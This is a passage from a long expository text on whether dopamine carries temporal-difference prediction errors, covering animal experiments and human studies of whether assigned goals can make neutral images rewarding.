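Inheritance could fix two separate parts of the temporal-difference rule, the reward that each event yields and the procedure that turns rewards and predictions into an error. Nativism is a claim about rewards, but neuroscientists have learned far more about errors, because dopamine seems to carry them. Their experiments bear on whether the procedure is built into the brain and whether an animal's beliefs can change the errors it produces.

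### Monkeys, juice and prediction errors

Dopamine neurons sit mostly in the midbrain and release much of their dopamine in the striatum, a deep structure involved in learning and choosing actions. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the firing of these neurons in monkeys matches the error of a temporal-difference learner. The monkeys received drops of juice, sometimes without warning and sometimes after a light. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes how the neurons responded. Suppose the juice is worth 1, the monkey has fully learned what the light means, and the delay between light and juice is too short for discounting to matter.

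| Event | Firing of dopamine neurons | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | Rises | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| The light comes on | Rises | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Juice arrives after the light | Stays about the same | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| No juice arrives after the light | Falls | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The dopamine neurons fired at the light, before the monkey had received any juice, because that was when its expected reward rose. Neurons that responded only to reward would have ignored the light and fired whenever juice arrived. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* adds that researchers had already linked a similar signal in honeybees to a different chemical, octopamine, so prediction errors may be common in animals with very different brains.

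Dopamine activity could match reward prediction error without causing learning, so experiments that stimulate or inhibit dopamine neurons give better evidence that it does. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that animals press levers to stimulate their dopamine neurons and avoid places where experimenters inhibit them. In one experiment, monkeys saw one picture before juice and another before juice plus stimulation. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, they preferred the picture that came with stimulation.

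The reward that enters the prediction error reflects how much the animal values the juice, not simply the amount. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, researchers gave two monkeys unpredicted drinks of up to 12 sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 millilitres. The neurons' responses followed a curve of how much each monkey valued the juice, rather than rising in a straight line with its volume. The brain must therefore convert the juice into something like its value to the animal before the dopamine neurons respond. The salt experiments support this, since the same salty taste had opposite effects on dopamine activity depending on whether the rats needed salt. But none of these recordings shows how the brain makes the conversion, or whether experience can alter it.

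### Learning by looking back

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the prediction-error account. They think dopamine marks an event as meaningful, which prompts the animal to search its memory for the cause. Vijay Namboodiri, who leads the group, gives an example in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*. Someone who feels sick after eating at a new restaurant will probably think back, blame the restaurant and avoid it. The diner has learned to predict the future by looking for the cause of a past event.

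In this theory the animal stores how often a cue came before a reward, and then uses Bayes's rule to turn that memory into a forecast:

P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a mouse hears a tone 100 times a day and gets cheese 10 times, always after a tone. Looking back each time it gets cheese, the mouse finds that a tone always came first, so the probability of a preceding tone is 1. Multiplying this by the ratio of cheese deliveries to tones, 10/100, gives the 10% chance of cheese that the mouse should expect after a tone.

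The two theories predict the same results for most experiments, including the ones with juice, so Jeong and colleagues designed 11 tests for which the predictions differ. In one, mice with no laboratory experience received drops of sugar solution at random moments, every 12 seconds on average. If dopamine carries a prediction error, its response to the sugar should shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Under the look-back theory, the response should grow, because a mouse needs some experience of sugar before a new drop can stand out against the usual rate. The response grew in every mouse. It is hard to explain this by saying that the mice slowly learned that sugar is good, because they licked eagerly from the first drop.

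In another test, mice learned that one cue led to a second cue, which led to sugar. The researchers suppressed dopamine from the start of the second cue until the sugar arrived. Under the standard rule, this should have stopped the mice from learning to expect sugar, but they all did. When the sugar stopped coming, dopamine still rose at the cue long after the mice had stopped licking in anticipation.

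These results are a problem for simple versions of the prediction-error theory, but much less of one for nativism, because the look-back theory also needs something to determine which events are worth explaining. Jeong and colleagues assume that some events are innately meaningful and that others become meaningful when the animal learns that they cause the innately meaningful ones. This closely resembles the distinction between primary and secondary reward, with a different account of how secondary rewards arise.

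### Errors that depend on what a mouse believes

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian, Burrell and colleagues defend the prediction-error account of dopamine with an experiment on 30 mice. All the mice first learned that water followed odour A 75% of the time and never followed odour B. Other trials were blank, with no odour or water. The researchers then split the mice into three groups, the first of which continued as before. The second group also got water without warning on most of the previously blank trials. The third got the same extra water, but always after a new odour, C.

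| Group | Chance of water after odour A | Chance of water on other trials | Licking after odour A | Dopamine response to odour A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra water | 75% | 0% | Unchanged | Not recorded in this phase |
| Extra water without warning | 75% | 50% | Fell | Fell |
| Extra water after odour C | 75% | 50% | Unchanged | Fell by less |

The second and third groups had the same chance of water with odour A as each other, and the same chance without it, so those chances can't explain why they behaved differently. Satiety can't explain it either, because both groups received the same amount of water.

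Qian and colleagues explain the difference by what the mice expected just before the odour. The error at odour A is the value of what it predicts minus the value of the moment before it. If water can arrive at any time without warning, waiting is itself quite valuable, so odour A is a smaller improvement. Suppose odour A always has a value of 0.6 and waiting has a value of 0.1 at first, which makes the error 0.5. Unannounced water might raise the value of waiting to 0.3 and cut the error to 0.3. When odour C announces the extra water, a waiting mouse knows that water is at least a few seconds away, so the value of waiting might be only 0.15 and the error 0.45.

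This explanation works only if the mouse keeps track of where it is in the waiting period. In the model that fitted best, the mouse can't tell exactly when the next trial will start, but it grows more confident that the trial is about to start as time passes. Mice in the group that received unannounced water behaved this way after odour B. They stopped licking, apparently because the odour meant no water would come for a while, and then gradually started again.

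Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of settings for the look-back model, and none reproduced the difference between the groups with extra water. They also trained small artificial neural networks to predict reward from the odours and water alone. The networks matched the dopamine responses and developed internal states resembling the mouse's supposed beliefs, although nobody had designed those states in advance.

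Other work suggests that dopamine prediction errors draw on knowledge held elsewhere in the brain. Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, link dopamine to inference while mice learn which actions are rewarded. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* traces some of the expectations behind the errors to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and spatial maps.

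So an animal's beliefs can change the errors that dopamine carries. But these beliefs are about when water will come, not whether it is worth having. In Qian and colleagues' explanation, only the predicted values change and the reward for a drop of water stays the same, so a nativist can accept both the finding and the explanation.

### A dispute about which model is too flexible

In a reply from Namboodiri's group, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) argue that the mice may have treated odours A and C as equivalent because both came before water. Water after odour C would then have done little to weaken the general memory that an odour comes before water. With this addition, the look-back model can explain the difference between Qian and colleagues' groups.

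The paper also describes a new and surprising result. Mice learned that each of two tones led to sugar half the time, then heard tone A without sugar until they stopped responding to it. During this period, some of the mice still got sugar after tone B. Most animals relearn quickly when a tone begins to bring a reward again, which shows that the original memory has survived. But the mice that had kept getting sugar after tone B were slow to relearn tone A, and 40% of them never did. In the look-back theory, each reward that arrives without tone A weakens the memory that tone A comes before rewards.

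A rival explanation is that the first group of mice had treated the unrewarded tones as a separate situation, leaving the old memory intact. To test this, the researchers gave another group five days of tone A alone, followed by days of tone B with sugar. If the old memory was already protected, the later sugar shouldn't have harmed it, but these mice also relearned tone A slowly. Suppressing dopamine when the sugar arrived after tone B protected the memory, which suggests that dopamine at the time of reward helps to erase it. The kind of neural network that had done well in Qian and colleagues' experiment did not reproduce these results.

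The standard rule also has difficulty explaining the speed of learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learn from each pairing of cue and reward is proportional to the time between rewards. A mouse whose rewards come ten times less often learns about ten times as much from each one, so both mice learn about the same amount in an hour of training. The standard rule could accommodate this result if the learning rate α rose with the time between rewards, but it doesn't explain why α would do so.

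More fundamentally, Namboodiri argues that nobody can refute the prediction-error theory, because its defenders can always redescribe the animal's states until the theory fits the data. Nativists face a similar charge, that they can choose a reward function after seeing the behaviour. In The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, the neuroscientist Joe Paton replies that the 2022 tests refuted one version of the theory and not the whole class. Paton's group repeated the tests and found that prediction-error models could explain most of the data. Both sides have now used this kind of flexibility to rescue a model, by adding an assumption about how mice group their experiences. The new memory experiments are harder to explain with prediction-error models than the earlier experiments were, but the dispute is still unresolved.

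### A circuit that computes errors without training

There is now good evidence that part of the brain is wired to compute temporal differences, though dopamine may have other roles too. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) first tested mice without natural reward. They altered the mice's dopamine neurons so that red light would activate them, and shone the light on the neurons' endings in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. They set the light's strength to release about as much dopamine there as a drop of water did. The light followed one odour on 75% of trials, and nothing followed the other.

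Over days of training, dopamine developed its classic pattern, rising at the odour that predicted the light, falling when the light failed to come, and rising less when the light came as expected. The new responses were about 5% as large as the response to an unexpected drop of water. Campbell and colleagues suggest that they stimulated too little of the dopamine system, on only one side of the brain, or that natural rewards supply something the light doesn't.

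The training had also changed D1 neurons, cells in the striatum named after the type of dopamine receptor they carry. Their response to the predictive odour grew gradually, but they didn't respond to the burst of dopamine. A value estimate should behave this way, because it reflects the coming reward and not the reward's arrival.

The researchers then took mice without this training and stimulated their D1 neurons directly, in seven patterns of different lengths and strengths. If the D1 neurons represent value V and the dopamine neurons receive γV(s′) − V(s), it is possible to work out in advance how dopamine should respond. Suppose the stimulation raises V from 0 to 10, holds it there and then drops it back to 0. In steps of one second, the error should be:

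| Stage of stimulation | Error if γ = 1 | Error if γ = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| It starts | 10 | 5.3 |
| It continues | 0 | −4.7 |
| It stops | −10 | −10 |

Dopamine activity rose when the stimulation began, settled below its normal level while it continued, and dipped when it ended. Stronger stimulation pushed activity further below normal in the middle stage. This pattern matches the column with discounting, not the one without it. D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to, so they probably cause the initial rise indirectly, by inhibiting other cells that normally inhibit dopamine neurons. A slower inhibitory effect then subtracts the recent signal.

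A further experiment tied this circuit to natural rewards. Campbell and colleagues trained mice to expect water after an odour, then used a drug to silence neurons in the same part of the striatum. The dopamine response to the odour shrank, and the response to predicted water grew sharply, as if the mice no longer expected it. The response to unpredicted water didn't grow. So the striatum appears to supply the prediction that the dopamine neurons subtract.

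The mice had no training on the task, so the experiment shows that the circuit doesn't need to learn each new task before it can compute an error. Its design is therefore probably inherited, as "hardwired" implies. But the mice were at least two months old and had been eating, drinking and exploring all their lives, so experience may have helped build the circuit. Recordings from very young animals would be needed to rule this out. The psychologist Kauê Costa also points out, in Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, that the researchers measured changes in the mice's facial movements after odour training, and that changes in their choices would be more convincing.

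With the discount factor of 0.53 per second, a reward three seconds away is worth only 15% of an immediate one, and a reward a minute away is worth almost nothing. People would need some other mechanism to pursue long projects. The figure also fits badly with one of the 2022 tests, in which Jeong and colleagues permanently lengthened the delay between a cue and sugar from three seconds to nine. With a factor of 0.53, the cue should have lost about 98% of its value, but the dopamine response to it didn't change significantly. Even with a factor of 0.9, which another group has estimated in mice, the loss should have been nearly half.

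These results don't explain why water is rewarding. Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton who admires the work, told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. Campbell and colleagues avoided the question by supplying the dopamine themselves. The circuit began to respond to a flash of light in the brain as it does to water, although the mice had no inherited liking for the light. This is direct evidence that the learning machinery can work with whatever reward signal it receives.

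In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice pressed a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. Mice working for food slow down once they are full, but these mice did not. Hunger and thirst therefore probably adjust the value of food and water before the signal reaches these neurons, and direct stimulation bypasses the adjustment.

### Errors about movement and action

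Some dopamine signals don't seem to concern reward. In 2019 Daw and his colleagues found that the dopamine neurons of mice in a virtual maze responded to a mixture of sights, movements and features of the task. They have since proposed that each neuron receives only part of the brain's information and so computes an error for that part alone, while the whole population still produces a general reward prediction error.

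Brown, Zi and colleagues (2026), in *Striatum-wide dopamine encodes trajectory errors separated from value*, studied mice moving towards goals. When a landmark appeared, dopamine release in the striatum reflected how the animal's speed and direction compared with the best path. It could rise or fall depending on whether the mouse was approaching the goal or drifting away. This signal was separate from the one for how much reward a cue predicted. According to Technology Networks, the team doesn't yet know whether the brain uses these signals for learning, steering in the moment, or both.

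A trajectory error makes sense only relative to a goal, so this finding somewhat supports the idea that goals shape the signals that guide behaviour. It doesn't show that goals create rewards, because a thirsty mouse heading for water would need to correct its course even if its only reason for going there were an inherited liking for water.

Dopamine at the rear end, or tail, of the striatum is more unusual. The Transmitter reports that dopamine neurons supplying this region respond to threats and not to reward, and that they seem to help mice learn what to avoid. Other researchers have found *action prediction errors* there. An action prediction error is the difference between what an animal does and how strongly it was already disposed to do it. A simple rule for learning from such errors is

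H ← H + α(1 − H)

where H is the strength of the tendency to take the action the animal has just taken. With a learning rate of 0.5, a mouse that turns left at a certain tone raises this tendency from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75 and 0.875. These are the same numbers as in the cheese example, but no reward appears in the rule. Repetition alone builds the habit. Reward may still be what gets the mouse to turn left the first few times, after which the habit can keep going without it.

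One test of a want is to cut its links to primary reward and see whether it fades. Value-free habits complicate this test because they can persist without reward. A retired clerk who still wakes at six and checks the post may have no reason left to do either, and her routine doesn't show that waking early has become rewarding in itself. To show that a person has acquired a new reward, researchers have to rule out habit as well as hidden links to old rewards.

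Songbirds may be the best example of an acquired standard. Jesse Goldberg's group found in 2016 that dopamine in a singing bird signals errors in its performance, according to The Transmitter. Many young songbirds learn to sing by copying an adult, so the standard for judging their notes probably comes partly from experience. A nativist could plausibly reply that the bird inherits a drive to match whatever song it memorised when young. Even then, experience would determine which notes count as success, so two birds with the same inherited drive could have different standards.

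The group also found that priorities can change the signal. When a female responded to a male's song, his dopamine neurons stopped responding to water and his own singing and responded to her calls instead. An inherited rule could produce this change, since courtship matters more to reproduction than a drink of water.

### Why dopamine rises on the way to a goal

In 2013 researchers reported that dopamine in rodents can climb steadily as the animal approaches a familiar reward. A learner that predicted the reward correctly should have no prediction error during the approach, so some neuroscientists concluded that dopamine signals value, which increases as the reward gets closer, rather than error. But when experimenters suddenly moved mice forward along a virtual track, dopamine jumped according to how much the value had changed, as expected if it signals prediction error.

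One explanation is that the brain has two ways of estimating value and uses the quicker one to train the slower. The quick system, probably in the frontal cortex, has a map of the surroundings and can work out how far away the reward is. The slow system, in the striatum, stores cached values. The error compares a mixture of both estimates for the new place with the cached value alone for the old one:

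error = r + γ[kV_map(s′) + (1 − k)V_cached(s′)] − V_cached(s)

The weight given to the map is k. Suppose k is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and the reward at the goal is 1. The map gives a place d steps from the goal a value of 0.9 to the power d. Early in training, while the cached values are still 0, the error on reaching a place three steps away is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.729, or 0.33. It rises to 0.36 at two steps and 0.41 at one. The animal can already navigate by the map but hasn't yet learned its cached values. Once it has, the two terms cancel and the climb disappears.

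Experiments fit this pattern fairly well. As mice ran between a large reward at one end of a track and a small one at the other, the climb in dopamine slowly shrank over long training and returned when the experimenters changed the rewards. When a rat found a reward at one place in a maze, its dopamine climbed more steeply on the next visit, even if it took another route. Cached values for the new route couldn't have changed that quickly, so the rat must have used some kind of map. Nobody has yet shown that blocking the path from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons eliminates the climb. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival explanation based on the timing of events.

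If the two-system explanation is right, planning can directly affect the signal that trains habits and cached values. A person who works out that a dull course leads to a job she wants could get a positive prediction error from enrolling, long before she has any experience of the course. Thinking would then influence learning more than a simple cached-value account allows. But the map only predicts how to reach the reward at the goal, and r still enters the equation separately.

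### Separating reward from expected reward

A built-in procedure for computing errors can therefore use very flexible inputs. Beliefs about timing, maps of a maze and perhaps memories of a song can all change the error while the procedure stays the same.

Dopamine recordings alone can't show whether reward functions change, because a burst of dopamine combines present reward with expected future reward. Suppose a woman unexpectedly wins a chess game and her dopamine neurons signal an error of 1. Winning may have a reward of 1 in itself, or it may have no reward of its own but raise by 1 the value of what she expects next, such as praise. The neurons would respond identically either way. The burst also wouldn't show that she enjoyed winning, because dopamine seems to have more to do with wanting than with liking.

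Researchers could separate these possibilities by following the signal over time. If winning matters only because it predicts praise, the error should fade after she has won many games unexpectedly without being praised. If the error persists, winning is probably rewarding in itself. A habit of playing chess would confuse this test less easily than a behavioural test, because a habit can keep her playing without making a win any better than she expected. The test wouldn't show whether winning became rewarding because she adopted it as a goal or whether she was born liking it. To find out, an experimenter would have to assign people the goal of reaching an outcome that meant nothing to them beforehand, and brain imaging studies have begun to do this.

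## Can a chosen goal turn a neutral event into a reward?

People have no innate desire to see a particular swirl of purple and green. According to nativists, such a picture can only become a secondary reward, which normally takes repeated pairings with an existing reward. In the goal-based view, adopting the picture as a goal should be enough to make it rewarding, even the first time it appears. Psychologists have tested this by naming meaningless pictures as goals and measuring how well people learn from them. This is the most direct laboratory test of the two views so far.

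### Learning from an image named once

In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) had volunteers choose repeatedly between two options, one of which was more likely to bring a good result. For some choices, the good result was points. For others, the researchers named an abstract image as the goal before the choice, and the good result was seeing that image again. Each image served as the goal only once, so it couldn't gain value gradually the way the tone did in the mouse's cage.

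The volunteers learned from both points and goal images, but less well from the images. Brain scans showed similar responses to the two in regions that release or receive dopamine, including the striatum. In one part of the striatum, however, activity resembling a prediction error wasn't statistically significant for goal images, although a whole-brain comparison found no difference between images and points.

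The prefrontal cortex seems to prepare the reward system for each new goal. When this region responded more strongly as people took in the goal, the later reward signals were more reliable. Learning from goal images also depended on working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds. People who did better on a separate working memory test learned better from them.

Baribault and Collins describe a similar experiment in *Differences in learning process dynamics when rewards are familiar versus instructed*. They traced the slower learning from goal images to a lower learning rate than for points. In some people, this difference in learning rate was absent or reversed.

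These results rule out the simplest nativist explanation, that each image became rewarding through its own history of pairings, but the images could still have stood for something people already found rewarding, such as success.

### Why images teach less well than points

In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, Molinaro and Collins tried to find out why goal images are less effective. Students had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures, such as vegetables or cartoon characters. The right key produced "+1" or the goal image, and a wrong key produced "+0" or another image labelled the nongoal. Students pressed a separate key to collect each good result, which showed whether they had recognised it.

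| Version | Students | Accuracy with points | Accuracy with goal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goal image on every trial | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| Same goal image throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |

Guessing would have given 33%, so the students learned a good deal from images that had meant nothing to them.

Forgetting which image was the goal explains little of the gap. Students rarely collected the wrong image, and those who had more trouble recognising goal images than points didn't have a noticeably larger gap in learning. The load on working memory matters much more, because a student who has to keep a new goal in mind on every trial has less capacity left to remember which key goes with the carrot. Using the same goal image throughout cut the gap from 14 percentage points to 3.

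The rest of the gap may come from weaker reward. In the version with a fixed image, students rated how rewarding it felt to get the goal image at 3.41 out of 5, and points at 3.60. In the model that best fitted their choices, a goal image was worth 0.94 of a point on average, but the 95% interval ran from 0.69 to 1.21, so this is weak evidence of a difference. When the image changed on every trial, the estimate from a model of this kind was 0.71, although a model with a lower learning rate for images fitted slightly better.

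A lower learning rate makes the value of the right key rise more slowly, but the value still approaches 1. If the reward is smaller, at 0.71, the value can never rise above 0.71, however long the student practises.

The students who saw the same images throughout also came to prefer the goal image. Before the instructions, they liked the future goal and nongoal images about equally, but by the end they rated the goal image an average of 0.65 points higher on a five-point scale. The goal may have made the image attractive, but the students had also seen it after more than a hundred correct answers, so its pairing with success could explain the change. McDougle and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this point because it never reused goal images.

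### Turning many goals into one rule

Molinaro and Collins have since proposed an explanation of how people get better at learning from goals. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, published in final form in 2026, they argue that people first hold a goal in working memory and compare each result with it. If the goals have something in common, people can reduce them to a simple rule, such as that purple images are good, and store it in long-term memory. They can then apply the rule automatically, which frees working memory for the task itself. Similarly, a chess novice might first memorise particular winning positions and later replace them with a rule about controlling the centre of the board.

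In one experiment, 54 students learned from one to four pairs of goal and nongoal images per block. Their accuracy fell steadily as the number of pairs rose, even though the screen showed the relevant pair before every choice. The students apparently kept track of the other pairs even though they didn't need to. They might also have been mixing up the images, so Molinaro and Collins ran another experiment with a fixed number of images.

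The 51 students in this experiment saw eight geometric figures that differed in shape, colour and filling, and four of them were goals. In some blocks a single feature identified the goals, for instance when all the filled figures were goals. In other blocks the students had to consider all three features together. The goals might then be a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle.

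Students saw the goal figures equally often in both types of block, but their accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher when a single feature was enough. They also recognised the goals better in those blocks, but an accuracy advantage remained after Molinaro and Collins allowed for mistakes in recognition.

Further experiments support the idea that people need a stable rule. Showing each goal image more often didn't improve learning when there were too many images to hold in mind. Learning got worse when the same image was the goal on some trials and the nongoal on others. Students who collected goal images faster also learned better, as we would expect if automatic recognition frees working memory. But better learning could also cause the faster responses, because a student who has learned the right key expects to see the goal and can react sooner.

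The experiments on "reward function compression" fit two descriptions. People may build a new reward function, as the phrase suggests and the goal-based view predicts. More modestly, they may learn to recognise success while the reward for success stays the same. Similarly, a monkey that learns that ripe fruit is red gets better at finding sweet fruit without any change in its liking for sugar. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish these possibilities.

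### Aiming for zero

Most people have long treated more points as better. In *When 0 is good*, Pan, Molinaro and Collins set a goal against that habit by telling 90 people to aim for "+1" in some blocks and "+0" in others. Accuracy averaged 83% when the goal was 1 and 77% when it was 0, and the gap narrowed with practice. If "+1" had kept its usual value, people aiming for 0 should have drifted towards the wrong keys, because those keys produced "+1". An instruction was evidently enough to overcome years of experience, with a small loss of accuracy.

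However, the experiment raises doubts about whether people were learning from reward at all. The model that best fitted their choices combined working memory with a habit-like process that strengthens any response a person makes, right or wrong. For both goals, a model with ordinary reward learning in place of the habit-like process did worse, because it couldn't explain how often people repeated the same mistakes.

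A person can remember that the left-hand key produced the goal and press it again, even if the goal did not act as a reward signal. This is especially easy when the correct key always works, as it did in this experiment and in the experiments on compression. McDougle and colleagues' task is less open to this objection, because a good option sometimes led to a bad result and people had to learn from a series of outcomes. Their brain evidence is still more important than the fact that people could do the task.

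### What the brain's value network tracks

The interpretation of that evidence depends on what those regions normally respond to. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, pointed out that most earlier studies had asked people to choose the item they liked best. This meant the most rewarding item also fitted the goal, so activity that seemed to track reward might have tracked fit with the goal instead.

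Frömer and colleagues separated reward from fit with a goal by asking people to pick the best of four consumer products in some blocks and the worst in others. The participants had already rated each product. Suppose a participant rated one product 2 and the other three 8. When she is looking for the worst, she picks the product rated 2, which is 6 points less rewarding than the alternatives but fits her goal 6 points better.

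In the 30 people who did this in a scanner, activity in the brain's value network rose with how much better the chosen product fitted the goal than the others did, not with how much more rewarding it was. This network includes parts of the striatum and prefrontal cortex. People also chose faster from more attractive sets when they wanted the best product, and more slowly when they wanted the worst.

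The goal didn't completely replace reward, though. The network was also more active when the whole set was attractive, whichever product people had to pick. It would be odd if people found identifying the worst product rewarding, so the activity may instead reflect how strongly the evidence favours one choice over another.

This finding partly supports the goal-based view, because it shows that a brief instruction can change activity in areas long associated with reward. But it also means that activity in these areas is weaker evidence of reward than researchers once thought, so a response there to a goal image doesn't prove that the image was rewarding.

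### The extra reward of choosing best

Goals may affect reward even when nobody assigns them. Suppose a woman orders chocolate ice cream, her favourite of the two flavours that a cart usually sells. She then sees that it also has pistachio, which she likes even more. The chocolate tastes the same, but she enjoys it less. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, explain such disappointments with the formula

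total reward = ω × goal signal + (1 − ω) × outcome

The goal signal is 1 if a person chose the best available option and 0 otherwise. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much reaching the goal counts compared with the outcome.

The model can explain some bad choices. In an earlier study of 800 people, one option gave 10 points a quarter of the time and another gave 1 point three-quarters of the time. People chose the 10-point option only 42% of the time, although it gave more than three times as many points on average. They had learned about the 10-point option alongside a better one and the 1-point option alongside a worse one.

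According to a rival theory, range adaptation, the brain rescales each outcome relative to the lowest and highest available in its context. To compare the theories, Molinaro and Collins gave 50 people two sets of three symbols, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points in each set. During training, the middle symbol in set A often appeared with that set's low symbol, which made it the best choice, while the middle symbol in set B often appeared with the high symbol, which was a better choice.

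Range adaptation predicts that both middle symbols are worth (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5. Suppose the new model also counts 50 points as an outcome of 0.5, and ω is 0.46, the average estimate in this experiment. The middle symbol's total reward is then 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73 when it is the best choice, and 0.27 when it isn't.

When people later chose between the two middle symbols, they picked the one from set A 76% of the time. They also estimated its worth at 56 points, compared with 39 for the other. Two further groups showed the same pattern. Habit could explain part of the preference, because people had more practice choosing the symbol from set A, but it doesn't easily explain the difference in their estimates.

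Range adaptation could still explain the result if people treated each pair of symbols as a separate context, since the symbol from set A would then be at the top of its range and the symbol from set B at the bottom. Molinaro and Collins tried to prevent this in one of the further groups by leaving the unavailable third symbol and its outcome on the screen, but the preference remained.

The extra reward for choosing well therefore seems to be real, but it may not come from a goal. The researchers assumed that people wanted to choose the best option and didn't manipulate that goal. An inherited dislike of missing out on something better could produce the same behaviour. The average weight ω was higher when people could see what the other options would have paid (0.60 versus 0.53), but both explanations predict this, because people need to know about the alternatives either to judge their success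 or to feel regret.

### When payment weakens interest

A 2010 brain imaging study by Kou Murayama and colleagues, *Neural basis of the undermining effect of monetary reward on intrinsic motivation*, found that paying people for success made it less rewarding. If success is rewarding because it has led to praise and money, payment might be expected to make it more rewarding. The 28 participants played a game in which they tried to stop a stopwatch within 50 milliseconds of the five-second mark. Half were promised 200 yen, about $2, for each success. The others were not promised money but received a similar amount afterwards.

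The researchers then left each person alone for three minutes with the game and other things to do. People who had earned money for each success played the game less than the others. Everyone then played again in the scanner, knowing they would earn nothing for success. Success still activated the striatum in people who had never been paid for it, but this response had almost disappeared in people who had been paid.

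Proponents of the goal-based view can say that payment replaced the goal of stopping the watch with the goal of earning money, so success without pay was no longer very rewarding. Nativists can explain the result as disappointment. Suppose success is worth 0.3 in itself and the money adds 1. A player who has learned to expect 1.3 from success has a prediction error of −1 the first time she succeeds without pay. The error should shrink as she gets used to playing without pay, so a longer unpaid session would help distinguish disappointment from a lasting change in what she finds rewarding.

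The effect on behaviour has held up fairly well. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined the results of 128 experiments and found that promised rewards such as money or prizes reduced people's later unpaid activity by about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, while praise increased it. Judy Cameron and other critics found that the harm was mostly limited to tasks people already enjoyed, and that rewards could increase interest in dull ones.

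The brain imaging result is less certain because each group had only 14 people. But Qingguo Ma and colleagues reported in 2014 that payment also weakened the brain's later electrical response to success in a stopwatch game.

### Is success an old reward?

Nativists have a good reply to the experiments with goal images. Children receive praise, affection and treats for doing what adults ask, so by adulthood success may be as well established a secondary reward as money. If so, a person who is told that a new image means success gives it the value that success already has. The sick mouse made a similar inference when it worked out that a lever leading to cheese now led to illness.

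This explanation fits most of the results. It explains why a single instruction is enough and why people can quickly learn to aim for 0. It also explains why people learn slightly better from points than from images, since they have had much more practice at treating points as success. On this account, language lets people connect a new symbol to an old reward at once, so they need no additional source of reward.

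Nativists can also argue that success is innately rewarding. In *Quantifying the psychological value of goal achievement*, Ballard, Farrell and Neal (2017) asked people to pursue two goals at once, offering $10 for reaching both on a randomly selected trial and between $0 and $10 for reaching only one. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Through the Goal Post*, people behaved as if reaching only one goal was worth less than the money it paid. They apparently disliked falling short, apart from any money they lost by it, but the experiment can't show whether that dislike was innate or learned.

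An inherited liking for information, of the kind that would support curiosity, may also have contributed to the results of the three-key experiments. At the start, a student who sees a goal image learns exactly which key is right, while one who sees a nongoal image can only rule out one of the three. A liking for information is a less likely explanation of McDougle and colleagues' results, because with two options, good and bad results can be about equally informative.

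To separate these explanations from the goal-based view, an experiment would need to remove the praise, scores and money that usually accompany success. Over many sessions, one group could reach assigned goals without any of these, while another group received them as usual. If success is a secondary reward, its value should gradually fall in the unrewarded group, and even a completely new goal image should produce a weaker response. A response that didn't weaken would be harder to interpret, because a few weeks without praise might not undo the effects of 20 years of it.

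The experiment could also separate reaching a goal from achieving something. After people had learned the right keys, a computer would take over on some trials and choose a key out of sight. The goal image would still come as a surprise, but it would reflect no credit on the person and teach her nothing about the keys. The explanations predict different responses to the image:

| Explanation | After many successes without praise or pay | When the computer produces the goal image |
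|---|---|---|
| Success is a secondary reward | Weaker, even for new goals | Weak, because luck seldom earns praise |
| Success is innately rewarding | Unchanged | Weak, because the person has achieved nothing |
| Goals determine what is rewarding | Unchanged while the person holds the goal | Strong, because the desired state has come about |

The researchers would have to make sure that people still wanted to see the image when the computer was choosing. If people stopped caring, the goal-based view would predict a weak response too.

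Studying goals that people choose for themselves would also help. In the experiments with images, the researchers picked the goals and the students took part for course credit. Some students may have wanted only to follow instructions, and pleasing an experimenter is plausibly a social reward. But people who choose freely tend to pick things that already appeal to them, so a fairer test would let each person choose one of several images she likes equally, then compare her responses to that image and to one that someone else chose for her.

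## Are pain and pleasure the brain's reward signals?

A child touches a hot stove, it hurts, and she doesn't touch it again. A dog gets a biscuit for sitting and sits more readily next time. People commonly describe pain and pleasure as the signals that train us. Thorndike's law of effect is close to this view, although he defined satisfaction by what an animal does rather than how it feels.

A feeling such as pleasure could correspond to any of several quantities in the temporal-difference rule. After the mouse has heard the tone and eaten the cheese hundreds of times, the cheese still gives a reward of 1, but the prediction error when it arrives is 0. If pleasure is the reward signal, the mouse should enjoy the cheese as much as ever, but if pleasure is the prediction error, the mouse should feel pleasure at the tone and no pleasure as it eats. Pleasure could also be an estimate of value,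 or not correspond exactly to any quantity in the rule.

### Rats that liked sugar but didn't seek it

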